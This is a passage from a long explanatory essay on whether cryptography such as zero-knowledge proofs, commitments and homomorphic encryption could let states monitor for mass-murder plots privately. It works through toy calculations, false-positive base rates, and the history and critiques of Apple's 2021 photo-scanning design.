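Claus Schnorr's protocol, from 1989, proves that someone knows a secret number. Suppose a laboratory worker's secret is 7, and a licensing office has published the matching public value, 13, which is the remainder when 2⁷, or 128, is divided by 23. The powers of 2 modulo 23 repeat every 11 steps, so arithmetic on the exponents is modulo 11. Anyone can recover 7 from 13 here by trying every exponent, but nobody knows how to do this in a reasonable time on an ordinary computer when the numbers are hundreds of digits long.

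1. The worker picks a random number, 3, and sends 2³, which is 8.
2. The verifier picks a random challenge, 4.
3. The worker multiplies the secret by the challenge and adds the random number. That gives 4 × 7 + 3 = 31, which leaves 9 modulo 11, and the worker sends 9.
4. The verifier compares 2⁹ with 8 × 13⁴. Both leave 6 modulo 23, so the verifier accepts.

A cheat who guesses the challenge in advance can prepare a first message that works for it. To do better than guessing, the cheat would have to be able to answer at least two challenges after sending the same first message. Suppose someone who has sent 8 can answer challenge 4 with 9 and challenge 5 with 5. Raising the challenge by 1 adds the secret to the response once more, so the secret is 5 − 9, or −4, which is 7 modulo 11. Anyone with both answers can therefore calculate the secret. A cheat who doesn't have it can prepare for only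 one of the 11 possible challenges, and real systems have so many that guessing is hopeless. (For the same reason, an honest worker must never use the same random number twice.)

The simulator works backward, picking a challenge and a response at random, say 2 and 5, and then calculating the first message that makes the check pass. Here that message is 4, because 2⁵ and 4 × 13² both leave a remainder of 9 when divided by 23. The record "4, 2, 5" passes the check even though the simulator never used the secret. Simulated records occur with exactly the same frequencies as real ones, so a real record contains no information about the secret beyond what the public value already contains.

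The live verifier is convinced because the first message arrived before the challenge. Anyone can fake the written record, because it doesn't show that order. The simulation assumes that the verifier chooses challenges at random, so protocols that have to withstand a verifier who might cheat need extra steps.

### Commitments

Most rules that matter for monitoring concern a body of data, so the prover first has to fix which data the proof covers. They do this with a commitment, a digital record that hides a value and stops its owner from changing it later.

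*PrETP*, by Balasch, Rial and colleagues, uses commitments to charge drivers for the roads they use without collecting their routes. A box in the car looks up the price of each stretch of road, commits to it, and sends the toll company the total. In a toy version, the box commits to a price of 4 by picking a random number, 2, and computing 2⁴ × 3² modulo 23, which is 6. It commits to a price of 6 by picking another random number, 4, and computing 2⁶ × 3⁴ modulo 23, which is 9.

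The company can multiply the two commitments to get 54, which leaves a remainder of 8. The box then reveals the total price, 10, and the total of the random numbers, 6. The company computes 2¹⁰ × 3⁶, also gets a remainder of 8, and knows the total is right without seeing either price. The box could still commit to a negative price to lower the total, so PrETP also requires proof that every price comes from the official list.

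The first commitment, 6, also equals 2¹ × 3¹, so it fits a price of 1 as well as a price of 4. For every possible price, there is a random number that gives the same commitment, which is why the commitment hides the price perfectly. But a driver who found the second combination could later claim the lower price. With numbers of realistic size, finding such a combination is as hard as recovering the secret in Schnorr's protocol.

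Many systems do both kinds of arithmetic on the 256-bit elliptic curves that American agencies' December warning has put in doubt. If someone breaks those curves, old commitments of this kind will still hide their contents, but their owners will be able to change what they committed to, and anyone will be able to work out a permit holder's secret from the public value. Commitments built from ordinary hash functions avoid this problem, but the company could no longer add up prices by multiplying the commitments.

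### From a conversation to a short proof

Schnorr's protocol needs a verifier who is present to issue a challenge. In 1986 Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir showed that the prover can instead hash the statement and the first message, and use the result as the challenge. Changing the first message changes the challenge unpredictably, so a cheating prover can't choose a message to suit the challenge. The finished proof is a single file that a court or a newspaper can check years later.

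A cheat can now try many first messages in private until a lucky challenge comes up, so the chance of success on each try has to be much smaller than in a live conversation. The Ethereum Foundation's *zkevm security foundations* (2025) sets a target of 128 bits for proofs on the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, meaning a forger should need around 2¹²⁸ attempts.

Proving that a program ran correctly takes many more equations than Schnorr's one. Suppose an approved search looks for account number 9 among the records 5, 9 and 12 and reports how many match. For each record, the prover writes down the difference d between the record and 9, a flag b that is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, and a helper number v. Each row has to satisfy two equations modulo 23:

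b × d = 0

d × v = 1 − b

| Record | d | b | v |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 19 (the same as −4) | 0 | 17 |
| 9 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 12 | 3 | 0 | 8 |

The first equation stops the prover from flagging a record that doesn't match, because b has to be 0 whenever d isn't. The second stops the prover from hiding a match, because when d is 0 the left side is 0 and b has to be 1. Adding up the flags gives the count.

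Writing equations by hand for every program is slow and invites mistakes. A zero-knowledge virtual machine, or zkVM, instead uses one set of equations for a whole processor. *Revealing Semantic Gaps in Zero-Knowledge Virtual Machines via Obligation-Targeted Semantic Fuzzing* (Wen, Ke and colleagues, 2026) describes the process. The zkVM runs an ordinary program and records every step in a long table, including the contents of the processor's memory. The equations, which number in the hundreds of thousands in a production system, then check that each instruction did what the processor's manual specifies.

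In a typical design, the prover turns each column into a polynomial (a formula such as x³ + 2x + 5) that passes through the column's values, and commits to the polynomial without sending the table. The equations between columns become equations between polynomials. Two different polynomials of degree one billion can agree at no more than a billion points, so if even one row is wrong, the two sides of an equation differ at almost every point. The hash determines a random point, and the prover reveals the values there, with evidence that they match the commitments. If there are 2¹²⁸ possible points, a false claim about a billion steps passes this check with a probability of about 2³⁰ in 2¹²⁸, or one in 2⁹⁸.

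Cryptographers call the result a SNARK, a succinct non-interactive argument of knowledge. "Succinct" means the proof is short and quick to check, even if the program ran for hours. "Argument" means soundness holds only against cheats with limited computing power. Some SNARKs also need a trusted setup, in which someone generates secret random numbers and is supposed to destroy them. Anyone who keeps the numbers can forge proofs, so a government that ran the setup alone could falsely prove that it had followed the rules. Newer designs, including STARKs, don't need a trusted setup.

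A short proof isn't necessarily private. a16z crypto's *Putting the zk in zkVM* points out that most zero-knowledge virtual machines (zkVMs), despite the name, leak some of the data unless the user wraps the proof in a second one, which takes a lot of computation. The firm added zero knowledge to its own zkVM, Jolt, in March 2026, which made each proof about 3 kilobytes longer. Anyone buying a zkVM for surveillance would need to ask whether its proofs keep the data private, because many cryptocurrency applications need only short proofs.

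### What a monitoring system could prove

An operator can prove that it ran the approved search rule without showing the data. The operator commits to the data, and the public learns the fingerprint (a hash) of the approved program. The proof then shows that a program with that fingerprint, run on that data, produced the reported result. *Verifiable Provenance of Software Artifacts with Zero-Knowledge Compilation* (Ron and Monperrus, 2026) describes a very similar system for compilers, which turn human-readable source code into machine instructions. In tests, the verifier rejected every attempt to swap the compiler, alter the source code, alter the output or reuse an old proof. The rule can stay secret if the agency commits to it and proves that it matches the one a judge approved.

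An agency could prove **that a count is correct**, such as how many people it searched or how many matches it found, by adding up flags as in the example above. A legislature could set a limit and check that the agency stayed under it, without learning whom the agency searched.

A buyer can prove they hold a permit without telling the seller their name. The licensing office signs a digital permit, and the buyer proves that they have a validly signed permit that covers, say, work with dangerous pathogens and hasn't expired. *zk-X509* (2026) does this with identity certificates that people already have, so the issuers don't need to change anything. But the proof shows only that whoever produces it has the permit's secret key, which the holder may have lent to a friend.

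In all three cases, whoever makes the proof normally has to read the data. A zero-knowledge proof hides the permit from the seller because the holder makes the proof at home. If an agency proves that it searched everyone's messages correctly, the proof hides the messages from the public, but the agency still has all of them. To keep them from the agency, a designer has to run the search on people's own devices, or combine the proof with homomorphic encryption or secure multiparty computation and accept the overhead of both.

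A proof also guarantees only what its equations require. In the search above, a programmer who forgot the second equation would let an operator hide a match and still produce a valid proof. Leaving out the first would let the operator flag an innocent person. Tests on honest runs would reveal neither mistake, because an honest operator fills in the right flags anyway. Wen and colleagues looked for such gaps by tampering with the recorded values and checking whether the equations still accepted them. Together with a search for ordinary malfunctions, this found 14 unknown bugs in six leading zkVMs, all since fixed. Their tool caught only 25 of 37 known bugs, so there are probably more still undiscovered.

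Even correct equations apply only to the program that ran. People review source code, but a zkVM runs the compiled version, and *Proving the Wrong Program* (2026) warns that a compiler bug can make the two behave differently. The proof would then be valid for a search that nobody approved. Ron and Monperrus's method can show which compiler produced a program, but not that the compiler was free of bugs.

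### Proving times and sizes

Much of the recent progress comes from developers trying to prove each block of Ethereum transactions before the next one arrives 12 seconds later. In May 2025, the company Succinct averaged 10.3 seconds per block with 200 graphics processors, according to The Block's *Succinct introduces zkVM ‘SP1 Hypercube,’ claims real-time Ethereum proving*. *Proving Ethereum in Real Time on 4 GPUs* (Sun, 2026) reports that by July 2026 a rival system, OpenVM, averaged 5.0 seconds with four newer processors and produced proofs under 300 kilobytes.

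A useful measure of systems that prove general programs is how many processor steps they can prove per second. In *Faster Real-Time Proving with OpenVM 2.0 Beta*, Sun (2026) describes a standard processor benchmark in which OpenVM proved 19.4 million steps per second on one graphics processor and 964 million on 64. a16z crypto's *Entering the era of lattice SNARKs*, from September 2026, gives over 10 million for a new version of Jolt on a MacBook, with proofs under 100 kilobytes. Proving a program with this version takes roughly 10,000 times as much work as running it, down from millions of times four years earlier. The release doesn't yet include zero knowledge.

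Researchers who use these systems but didn't build them tend to report slower results, often on older versions or hardware. *Evaluating Compiler Optimization Impacts on zkVM Performance* (2025) timed 58 programs, and one zkVM, RISC Zero, took from half a second to 35 minutes to prove them. Ron and Monperrus needed a median of 79 seconds to prove a compilation that normally takes 9 milliseconds, and their proofs ranged from 0.2 to 114 megabytes. Checking a proof took about 49 seconds, so recompiling would have been faster for a verifier who was allowed to see the source code. Such figures go out of date quickly. *PP-Mark* (2026) proves facts about watermarks in AI-generated images. Its proof shrank from 40.7 to 2.8 megabytes, and the estimated time fell from 49 to 17 seconds, after its developers moved to a newer zkVM and improved their own code.

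At these speeds, a state could prove that it ran a simple search of a national database correctly. If checking each record takes 10,000 processor steps, checking 100 million records takes a trillion. OpenVM's 64 graphics processors could prove that many steps in about 17 minutes, and Jolt on the MacBook could do it in about 28 hours. A search that ran a neural network on every record would take far longer to prove.

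### False and missing data

All of these proofs are about committed data, which may not match what happened in the world. *VPriv*, by Popa, Balakrishnan and Blumberg, describes a road toll system in which a device in each car uploads times and places under random tags. At the end of the month, the driver proves what the car owes without revealing which tags were its own. A driver who switches the device off before a toll road and on again afterwards can still produce a valid proof of the toll for all the other roads, but the state loses the toll for the unrecorded one.

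Balasch and colleagues have the same difficulty in PrETP. Their cryptography catches a false total or an invented price. It can't catch a box that is switched off or that receives a fake GPS signal, because the box then commits to a false journey and calculates the toll for it correctly. Both systems therefore rely on cameras or police at random, secret places to record license plates. If a camera sees a car, the driver has to show that the car reported being there at that time. Popa and colleagues calculate that with checks on a tenth of toll roads, a driver has a 95 percent chance of meeting one within 29 minutes. (They treat each minute as a one-in-ten chance, and 0.9²⁹ is about 5 percent.)

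The spot checks reveal where some cars were, so the system needs a little ordinary surveillance to deter cheating in the private part. That seems acceptable for tolls, because most drivers will pay if the likely fine is larger than the toll, and the state loses little when one of them gets away with it. Mass murder is different. Bostrom's argument for surveillance is about people whom punishment doesn't deter, and one of them might be able to kill many people after evading the system once, just by leaving a phone at home.

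Designers have other ways to link data to real events. One is to use a sensor that records the events itself. Bogdanov's *I was in town, but you won't know where or when* describes a prototype from the Estonian company Cybernetica that proves how far a car has driven inside a territory without revealing the route. The prototype was inspired by an Estonian subsidy that required electric-car buyers to do 80 percent of their driving in the country. The proof depends on a tracker that the owner could move to another car. A second way is to get a signature from someone with no reason to lie, such as the office that issues a permit, though the office can make mistakes or take bribes. Inspectors can also compare the data with an independent record. Popa and colleagues suggest checking a car's reported mileage against its odometer once a year. This would expose a tracking device that was often switched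 off, but wouldn't reveal where the car had been.

The agency doing the surveillance can also leave things out. It might commit to one database, prove that it ran only the approved search on it, and keep a second copy for searches it doesn't report. The proof would still be valid because it covers only the reported search. Preventing unreported searches means keeping readable data out of the agency's hands, for example by splitting the decryption key among several independent bodies that each log every request.

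## Could a state scan every message and see only the dangerous ones?

An agency can search messages without collecting them in readable form by sending its search program to people's phones. The agency encrypts the program so that nobody can study it and learn what to avoid. Each phone runs the encrypted program on its owner's messages, and the agency decrypts only the result. Trask proposed this in 2017, with a prototype that detected spam. *Privacy-preserving Surveillance Methods using Homomorphic Encryption* (Bowditch, Abramson and colleagues, 2020) adapted the idea to detecting terrorism.

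### The encrypted classifier

The search program is a classifier that sorts messages by whether they support the Islamic State (ISIS). It uses logistic regression, one of the simplest methods in machine learning. Training gives every word in a vocabulary a weight, which is high if the word tends to appear in pro-ISIS messages. The classifier adds up the weights of the words in a message, plus a constant, to get a score m. It then estimates the probability that the message is pro-ISIS as 1/(1 + e^−m).

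Suppose "attack" has a weight of 2, "brothers" 1 and "football" −3, and the constant is −1. A message with "attack" and "brothers" scores 2, which gives a probability of 88 percent. A message with "attack" and "football" scores −2, which gives 12 percent.

The scheme has four steps:

1. The agency trains the classifier on messages from past investigations.
2. It encrypts the weights with its own public key and sends them to every phone.
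3. When someone sends a message, the phone combines the encrypted weights of the words in it and sends the encrypted score to the agency.
4. The agency decrypts the score. If the probability is below a threshold, the agency ignores it. If it is above, the agency uses it as probable cause for a warrant to read the person's messages.

The phone only has to add encrypted numbers, so Paillier's scheme is enough. Multiplying two encrypted weights gives an encryption of their sum, and a 20-word message takes about 20 multiplications. Bowditch and colleagues compare the result to an airport metal detector, which picks out a few passengers for a search and which nobody can practice evading at home. Winston can't practice evading the scan either, because he can't read his messages' scores.

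They tested the classifier on about 37,000 messages, some from ISIS supporters and others merely about ISIS. It sorted 93.0 percent correctly with 1,000 word features and 95.5 percent with 7,000. Adding more features did not help.

An accuracy of 95.5 percent still means one mistake in every 22 messages, and the paper doesn't report how many were false alarms. If the classifier wrongly flagged ordinary messages that often, someone who sent 20 messages a day would be flagged almost once a day on average. The classifier also learned to recognize ISIS supporters, most of whom are not planning an attack, and it had no examples of people who plan attacks without expressing support for ISIS.

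### Larger models

Neural networks can now run in the same arrangement, with an encrypted model and readable data. Intoci, Sav and colleagues (2023) tested this in *slytHErin* with a 50-layer network that recognizes handwritten digits. A batch of 585 images took 45 minutes on server processors, or 4.62 seconds per image. That was about 7 percent slower than encrypting the images and leaving the model readable. When they encrypted both and split the key among three organizations, the time fell to 2.09 seconds per image, because the organizations could refresh the noisy ciphertexts together and avoid the slow bootstrapping step.

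Recent systems can run language models on encrypted messages, but they leave the model's weights readable. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) ran BERT-Base, an older language model often used for sorting text, in 15.0 seconds on one Nvidia H100 processor and 4.94 seconds on eight. An earlier system took about ten minutes on an older chip. Llama-3-8B, a much larger model, took 94.5 seconds on one H100 to read a 128-token message. Two months earlier, *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reported 366 seconds for much the same task. A classifier has to read a message but not write a reply, so these times are close to the total time for a check.

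Fan and colleagues say that their system does not protect the model's weights. If a state used it for surveillance, whoever ran the computation could read the weights and work out what the state was looking for.

Scanning a whole population's messages would also still take a great deal of computation. If 300 million people each send 20 messages a day, checking them all with BERT-Base at 15 seconds each would take about a million H100s running around the clock. Llama-3-8B would need about 6.6 million. Any phone can add up encrypted word weights, but that is a crude way to judge what someone means.

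### The hidden program

Encrypting the weights hides them from the public as well as from plotters. Bowditch and colleagues concede that the agency could include an "encrypted identity function", a hidden program that copies out the message. They assume it wouldn't, because regulations forbid it to collect messages and it doesn't trust its own employees with them. But if citizens could rely on the agency's restraint, they would have much less need for the encryption.

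The agency can learn which words a message contains just by choosing the weights. Suppose the phone reports whether each of three words occurs, and the agency has secretly given "strike" a weight of 1, "union" 2 and "Friday" 4. Each combination of words produces a different score between 0 and 7. A score of 5 can only be 1 + 4, so the message contained "strike" and "Friday" but not "union".

The agency can keep doubling the weight for each additional word. Paillier's scheme can encrypt any number smaller than n, and a 600-digit n leaves room for nearly 2,000 doublings. One score could therefore reveal which of nearly 2,000 words a message contained. The phone's owner wouldn't notice, because an encryption of 1 looks as random as an encryption of a 600-digit number.

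The random numbers in the ciphertexts can also leak the message. The agency chooses one to encrypt each weight, and when the phone multiplies the encrypted weights, it multiplies these random numbers too. If the agency used a different small prime for each word, it could recover the product of the primes from the encrypted score and factor it to list the words. The phone can prevent this by multiplying the score by an encryption of zero made with its own random number.

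Even an honest agency learns more than it needs, because it decrypts every score, including the ones it has promised to ignore. It could use the scores to rank the whole population by apparent sympathy for ISIS.

A better design would compare the score with the threshold while the score is still encrypted and release a single bit, yes or no, so the weights 1, 2 and 4 would no longer reveal the message. Paillier's scheme can't make that comparison, so the design would need fully homomorphic encryption or several independent bodies that compute the answer together.

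The agency could still misuse the single bit. It could choose weights that detect whether a message mentions a union, then send out new weights the next day to detect something else. To rule this out, the agency would have to commit to weights that an outside body had approved, then give a zero-knowledge proof that the encrypted weights on the phones are the same ones. Each phone could check the proof. It could also compare the fingerprint of its encrypted weights file with a published one, so that the agency couldn't send a special version to a journalist.

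### Approving a secret

The proof shows only that the weights are the approved ones, so someone has to decide which weights to approve. A judge could read 7,000 word weights and ask why "mosque" had such a high one. A reader could learn very little from a neural network's millions or billions of weights, though, so approvers would have to judge the network by how it behaves on test messages, such as sermons, union meetings, crime fiction and jokes. But a developer who wanted to target a group could train the network to react to a phrase that testers were unlikely to think of.

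Publishing the weights would let anyone look for such problems, but plotters could then rewrite their messages until they scored below the threshold. In *How Cryptography Could Enable Privacy-Preserving Surveillance*, Heston is enthusiastic about the general idea but warns that if one party holds the data and another the algorithm, it becomes harder to notice that the algorithm is biased or wrong.

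The approvers also have to approve the classifier again after each round of training, because training changes its weights. In Bowditch and colleagues' design, the messages that the agency obtains by warrant become new training data. Those messages come only from people the classifier has already flagged, so they contain nothing about the plotters it missed.

### 300,000 false alarms

Suppose the approvers do their work well, the classifier is far better than the one from 2020, and 100 people in a country of 300 million are plotting mass murder. The classifier flags 99 percent of the plotters and only 0.1 percent of everyone else.

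| | Number of people | Flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plotters | 100 | 99 |
| Everyone else | 299,999,900 | about 300,000 |

Only about one flagged person in 3,000 is a plotter, even though the classifier is 990 times as likely to flag a plotter as an innocent person. Only one person in 3 million is a plotter to begin with, and multiplying those odds by 990 raises them to only about one in 3,000. For true and false flags to be equally common, the false-positive rate would have to be about one in 3 million.

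These are rates per person, and a classifier that checks messages has many chances to be wrong about each person. At 20 messages a day, someone sends 7,300 a year. Keeping that person's yearly risk of a false flag at 0.1 percent would take a rate of about one false alarm in 7 million messages. Equal numbers of true and false flags over a year would take about one in 22 billion. (This treats every mistake as independent. In practice the mistakes would fall repeatedly on the same people, such as crime novelists, so fewer people would be flagged but some of them constantly.)

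A National Research Council committee reached a similar conclusion in *Protecting Individual Privacy in the Struggle Against Terrorists* (2008). It called automated terrorist identification "neither feasible as an objective nor desirable as a goal", because false leads would overwhelm any reasonable number of investigators. It contrasted this with credit card fraud detection, where companies have many confirmed cases to learn from and can usually clear up a false alarm by contacting the customer.

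The committee also wrote that without a near-perfect profile of a terrorist, no system can examine people's records and expose only the terrorists' records, even in principle. It called the private examination of identifiable records "fundamentally a contradiction in terms". Cryptography can guarantee that the agency sees only flagged messages, but it does not make the classifier that flags them more accurate.

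Some of the committee's argument is dated, since it was writing long before modern language models. Its harshest criticism was of open-ended searches for anything unusual, and it thought that searching for known patterns could help investigators decide where to look. But it also held that officials should never arrest or search anyone based on a data-mining result alone, whereas Bowditch and colleagues would let a score justify a warrant.

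Newer evidence comes from Lawrence, Kansas, where schools used a program called Gaggle to monitor students. Gaggle raised more than 1,200 alerts in ten months, according to an Associated Press analysis carried by Fortune (2025), and school officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be nonissues. More than 200 alerts came from homework. This is one district, and nobody knows what the program missed. Still, most of the alerts were false, even though troubled teenagers are far more common than people plotting mass murder.

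A system with this many false alarms could still be useful. If an investigator spent ten hours on each of the 300,000, the work would occupy about 1,700 people for a year. A government that believed one of the 99 plotters could kill a million people would probably consider that worthwhile. But investigators would be reading the private messages of 300,000 innocent people, so the government could no longer claim to see only the dangerous messages.

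Raising the threshold would spare some of those people and let some plotters through. Bond (2026), in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, reports on a dispute over a similar decision. The lawsuits allege that OpenAI's global affairs team overruled recommendations to alert police about the alleged shooter in Tumbler Ridge, the site of one of Canada's deadliest mass shootings. OpenAI denies this. Whoever is right, an official setting a threshold after a massacre will be under pressure to set it low.

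### Threats nobody has described

A classifier learns from examples, but Bostrom's argument is largely about dangers that have no examples yet. In his easy-nukes world, any classifier trained before the discovery would ignore a message about a battery, a metal object and two sheets of glass. The 2008 committee likewise said that historical data "does not account for unprecedented events", but added that analysts can also search for plots they have only imagined.

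Once a state knows about a new weapon, it can update the classifier to search for it. But the people who build, approve and test the classifier may then all have to learn how to make the weapon. Secrecy is especially valuable for a weapon anyone can make, and each outside check on the classifier increases the number of people who know how.

A capable language model might do better because it could work out that an unfamiliar procedure was deadly. The search rule would then be something like "flag anything that could kill a great many people". Such a rule is hard to test in advance and would probably flag many chemistry students and worried scientists.

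After discovering a new threat, the state might also want to know who had already discussed it. A system that checks each message once and keeps nothing can't provide that information. After Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American surveillance, the government asked whether software could replace bulk collection, which stores the communications of large numbers of people who are not suspects. The National Research Council's *Bulk Collection of Signals Intelligence* (2015) concluded that no software can fully replace it for questions about the past.

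The National Research Council's 2015 committee described a trade-off between intrusive collection that may catch unforeseen threats and narrower collection that may miss them. It did not say that bulk collection should continue, and it took no position on whether machine filtering by itself violates privacy. Phones could reduce the trade-off by rescanning their stored messages with new model weights, but a careful plotter would have deleted the messages. A central archive of encrypted messages would preserve them, but it would stay private only as long as the encryption held.

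### Leaving the monitored channel

The system could catch the assumed 99 percent of plotters only if nearly all of them discussed their plans on monitored phones, in words the classifier understands. The National Research Council's 2008 committee expected terrorists to use encryption, code words and multiple identities. A plotter could encrypt a message in a separate program and paste in the result, use an old phone, or meet the others in a park. Someone working alone might never write to anyone about the plan.

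If half the plotters did one of these things, the system would flag about 50 plotters and the same 300,000 innocent people. The plotters it missed would probably be the more careful ones, who are also more likely to succeed.

A plotter could even evade detection while still using the monitored app. The agency's encryption key is public, so a modified phone could encrypt and send a harmless score of −5, which the agency couldn't distinguish from a real one. A zero-knowledge proof that the score was computed from the message actually sent would prevent this, but it wouldn't stop plotters from using code words.

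Bowditch and colleagues assume that Winston can't switch the program off. To ensure this, a state would have to control what software people install and ban messaging apps that leave out the check. Checking content on the owner's device before it is encrypted and sent is called client-side scanning, and Apple later designed a version for photos. Apple could add scanning to its own phones, but a search for mass murderers would have to cover every device a plotter might use.

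Monitoring can still do some good by driving plotters away from convenient messaging. The 2008 committee argued that terrorists are at a disadvantage when they have to abandon familiar methods for untested ones. A group that needs to recruit strangers and coordinate across several countries would find it much harder to operate without such messaging. But Bostrom's five semi-skilled people making a pathogen could share a house and talk in person.

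### Staged checks and better AI

Supporters of the idea can reply that a state could use several checks in sequence. Suppose a second, equally accurate classifier examines only the people the first flagged. If the two make unrelated mistakes, the second leaves 98 plotters and about 300 innocent people. A third would leave 97 plotters and probably no innocent people.

Two classifiers that read the same messages tend to make the same mistakes. If one flags a chapter of a thriller, the other may well flag it too. If the second cleared only nine out of ten false alarms, 30,000 innocent people would remain flagged. A check that uses different evidence, such as purchases of laboratory equipment, should do better, since the novelist probably hasn't bought any. The 2008 committee also preferred such evidence because judging people's intentions from what they read and whom they talk to intrudes on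 privacy much more than checking whether they have acquired the means to do harm.

Staged checks also save computing time, which is why the 2015 committee recommended running fast filters before slow ones. If simple word weights cleared 99.9 percent of messages, Llama-3-8B could process the rest on about 6,600 H100s instead of 6.6 million.

Encryption makes that saving hard to achieve privately. The result of the quick check is encrypted, so the phone can't use it to choose which messages get the second check. If the agency decrypts the result and then requests a second check from the phone, it has already learned whom to suspect, and the phone's owner may notice the request. If every phone runs both checks on every message, nobody learns anything early, but the saving disappears. A sealed chip could run both checks quickly, but people would have to trust the chip.

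Better AI would help at every stage. Heston argues that the more of this work a machine can do, the less humans need to look. A model that reads a whole conversation can recognize homework, sarcasm and song lyrics, which a program that only counts words cannot. AI has improved too quickly since 2020 for anyone to treat a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent as a permanent limit.

Cryptography could also help measure that rate. Phones could run a new classifier for a trial period and use secure multiparty computation to publish only the total number of flags. Because plotters are so rare, almost every flag would be false, and dividing the total by the population would give the false-positive rate without identifying anyone. Separate totals for large groups would show whether the mistakes fell mostly on one religion or region.

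No such trick works for the detection rate. To be 95 percent confident that a classifier catches at least 99 percent of plots, testers would have to see it catch 299 real ones in a row. There have been far fewer than 299 plots to kill millions of people. Testers can invent some, but that would show only that the classifier can catch plots they were able to imagine.

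## What happened when companies and governments tried to scan private messages?

Most attempts to scan private photos and messages have looked for images of child sexual abuse, not for plots to commit mass murder. Such images are easier to detect than plots. Child protection groups keep databases of images that people have already confirmed as abuse, so a program can search for copies without judging what anyone means. The crime is also far more common, so companies have plenty of real cases on which to test their software. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which collects reports in the United States, received 20.5 million reports in 2024.

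Success at finding copies of known images is therefore little evidence that a classifier could recognize a plot. The closest equivalent would be a search for copies of known weapon designs, which would miss any new design. The political problems are more similar, because a state that wanted to search everyone's phones for plotters would also have to persuade people to accept the scanner, decide who controls it and pass a law.

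### Apple's photo scanner

In August 2021 Apple announced that it would check photos that American users uploaded to its iCloud storage service. Other companies already compared uploads with known abuse images on their own servers. Apple wanted to do it without looking through people's photos, so it moved part of the check onto the phone. The design had five steps:

1. **The phone computes a perceptual hash.** An ordinary hash changes completely when one pixel changes. Apple's version, NeuralHash, used a neural network to describe what a picture looks like, so a resized copy would normally get the same hash. The security researcher Caudill (2021) pointed out that Microsoft's PhotoDNA gives an altered copy only a similar hash. An identical one is much easier to match under encryption.
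2. **The phone looks the hash up in a blinded list.** Apple scrambled the hashes of known abuse images with a secret key and put the scrambled list on every phone. Owners couldn't read the list, and the phone couldn't tell whether a photo matched.
3. **The phone attaches a voucher.** Along with each photo, it uploaded an encrypted file that contained a low-resolution copy. Apple could open the outer layer of the file only if the photo matched.
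4. **A threshold keeps isolated matches closed.** Inside each matching voucher was one share of a second key, which unlocked the low-resolution copies. Apple planned to require 30 matches at first, according to MacRumors' *Apple Outlines Security and Privacy of CSAM Detection System in New Document* (2021).
5. **A person checks the result.** A reviewer would look at the low-resolution copies and, if they showed abuse, Apple would close the account and report it to NCMEC.

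The second and third steps are a form of private set intersection. Suppose Apple's secret key is 5, all arithmetic is modulo 23, and an image on the list has the hash 4. Apple computes 4⁵, which is 12, and puts 12 in the list. A phone that holds a copy of the image uses the photo's hash to find the right position in the list, and reads 12 there. The phone picks a random number, 3, and raises both 12 and the hash, 4, to that power. It uses the first result, 3, to lock the voucher, and sends the second, 18, along with it. Apple raises 18 to the power of its secret key, 5, gets 3 and opens the voucher.

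Now suppose an innocent photo has the hash 9 and happens to point to the same position. The phone again locks the voucher with 3, but this time it sends 9³, which leaves 16. Apple raises 16 to the power 5, gets 6, and can't open the voucher. The phone did the same work both times and never learned which image the 12 stood for. (The real protocol uses a second random number, so that a failed attempt gives Apple no information about the photo.)

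The fourth step is Shamir's method from the judges' example, with 30 shares instead of two. Decentralized Thoughts' *The Private Set Intersection (PSI) Protocol of the Apple CSAM Detection System* (2021) describes the combination as a threshold version of private set intersection, which reveals matches only once there are enough of them. Phones would also have sent some dummy vouchers, so that Apple couldn't count an account's real matches before they reached the threshold.

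Apple claimed that the chance of wrongly flagging an account was one in a trillion, according to *Apple’s CSAM System … Walking A Fine Balance?* (2021). The chance was that low mostly because Apple would flag an account only after 30 matches. Apple assumed that NeuralHash would wrongly match one photo in a million. At that rate, a library of 10,000 photos has about a 1 percent chance of containing at least one false match, so flagging accounts after a single match would wrongly flag about 10 million out of a billion people with libraries that size. The chance of 30 false matches in the same library is far below one in a trillion, if the errors are independent.

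The calculation covers accidental false matches, but within two weeks programmers were producing them deliberately. On August 18 a developer published a copy of NeuralHash extracted from Apple's own software. Within hours, someone had made a gray image that depicted nothing but had the same hash as a photo of a dog. In principle, an attacker could send a victim 30 harmless-looking pictures that matched the list.

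Apple replied that the published version was not the final one and that it had planned for such forgeries. Educated Guesswork, a newsletter by the engineer Eric Rescorla, quotes Apple's description of a second, independent hash that its servers would compute before any person saw the pictures. Framing someone this way would probably have been hard, because an attacker would have had to obtain hashes from the blinded list, fool a second program they couldn't examine, and then fool a human reviewer.

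Evading the scanner was easier. Lukas Struppek and colleagues at the Technical University of Darmstadt showed that small edits to a picture could change its NeuralHash. The scanner could still have caught careless offenders and helped rescue children, but a determined killer would take the trouble to evade it.

Apple postponed the system in September 2021 and abandoned it in December 2022, the same day it announced end-to-end encryption for iCloud photos, which means that only users hold the keys. In a 2023 letter to a child safety group, Apple's head of user privacy, Erik Neuenschwander, wrote that scanning private storage would create new openings for data thieves and could lead to demands to search for other content. Apple had dismissed much the same worry two years earlier. No one had broken the cryptography, and *crypto in context*, a paper on the ethics of cryptographic design, notes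 that critics largely accepted Apple's security proofs and objected to the system around them.

### "Bugs in our Pockets"

*Bugs in our Pockets* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) contains the fullest statement of those objections. Its 14 signatories include Whitfield Diffie, who helped invent public-key cryptography, and Ronald Rivest, one of the inventors of RSA. They accept that client-side scanning would send little or nothing to the authorities unless it found something, but they still regard it as bulk interception because the program searches everyone's data without a warrant or any suspicion.

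Abelson and colleagues' main argument against scanning on the phone is that the scanner can reach everything there, including notes and photos that the owner never shares, while scanning on a company's server can reach only what people choose to send there. Supporters had presented scanning on the phone as a privacy feature because the photos stay with their owner. Apple promised to check only photos on their way to iCloud, but that limit was a policy that a software update could change.

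They also argue that nothing in the design limits the search to child abuse. The phone compares one set of numbers with another, and a hash of a banned cartoon looks just like a hash of an abuse image. The list is blinded so that offenders can't study it, which also prevents everyone else from checking it. Putting a scanner on a billion phones also gives criminals and foreign intelligence services more code to attack, and offenders can take the program apart to learn how to avoid it.

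Anunay Kulshrestha and Jonathan Mayer of Princeton reached a similar view after building a working system for private matching in end-to-end encrypted messages. They had built it before Apple announced its own. In August 2021 they wrote in the *Washington Post* that the technology was dangerous because they could find no way to stop a government from using it to look for political content.

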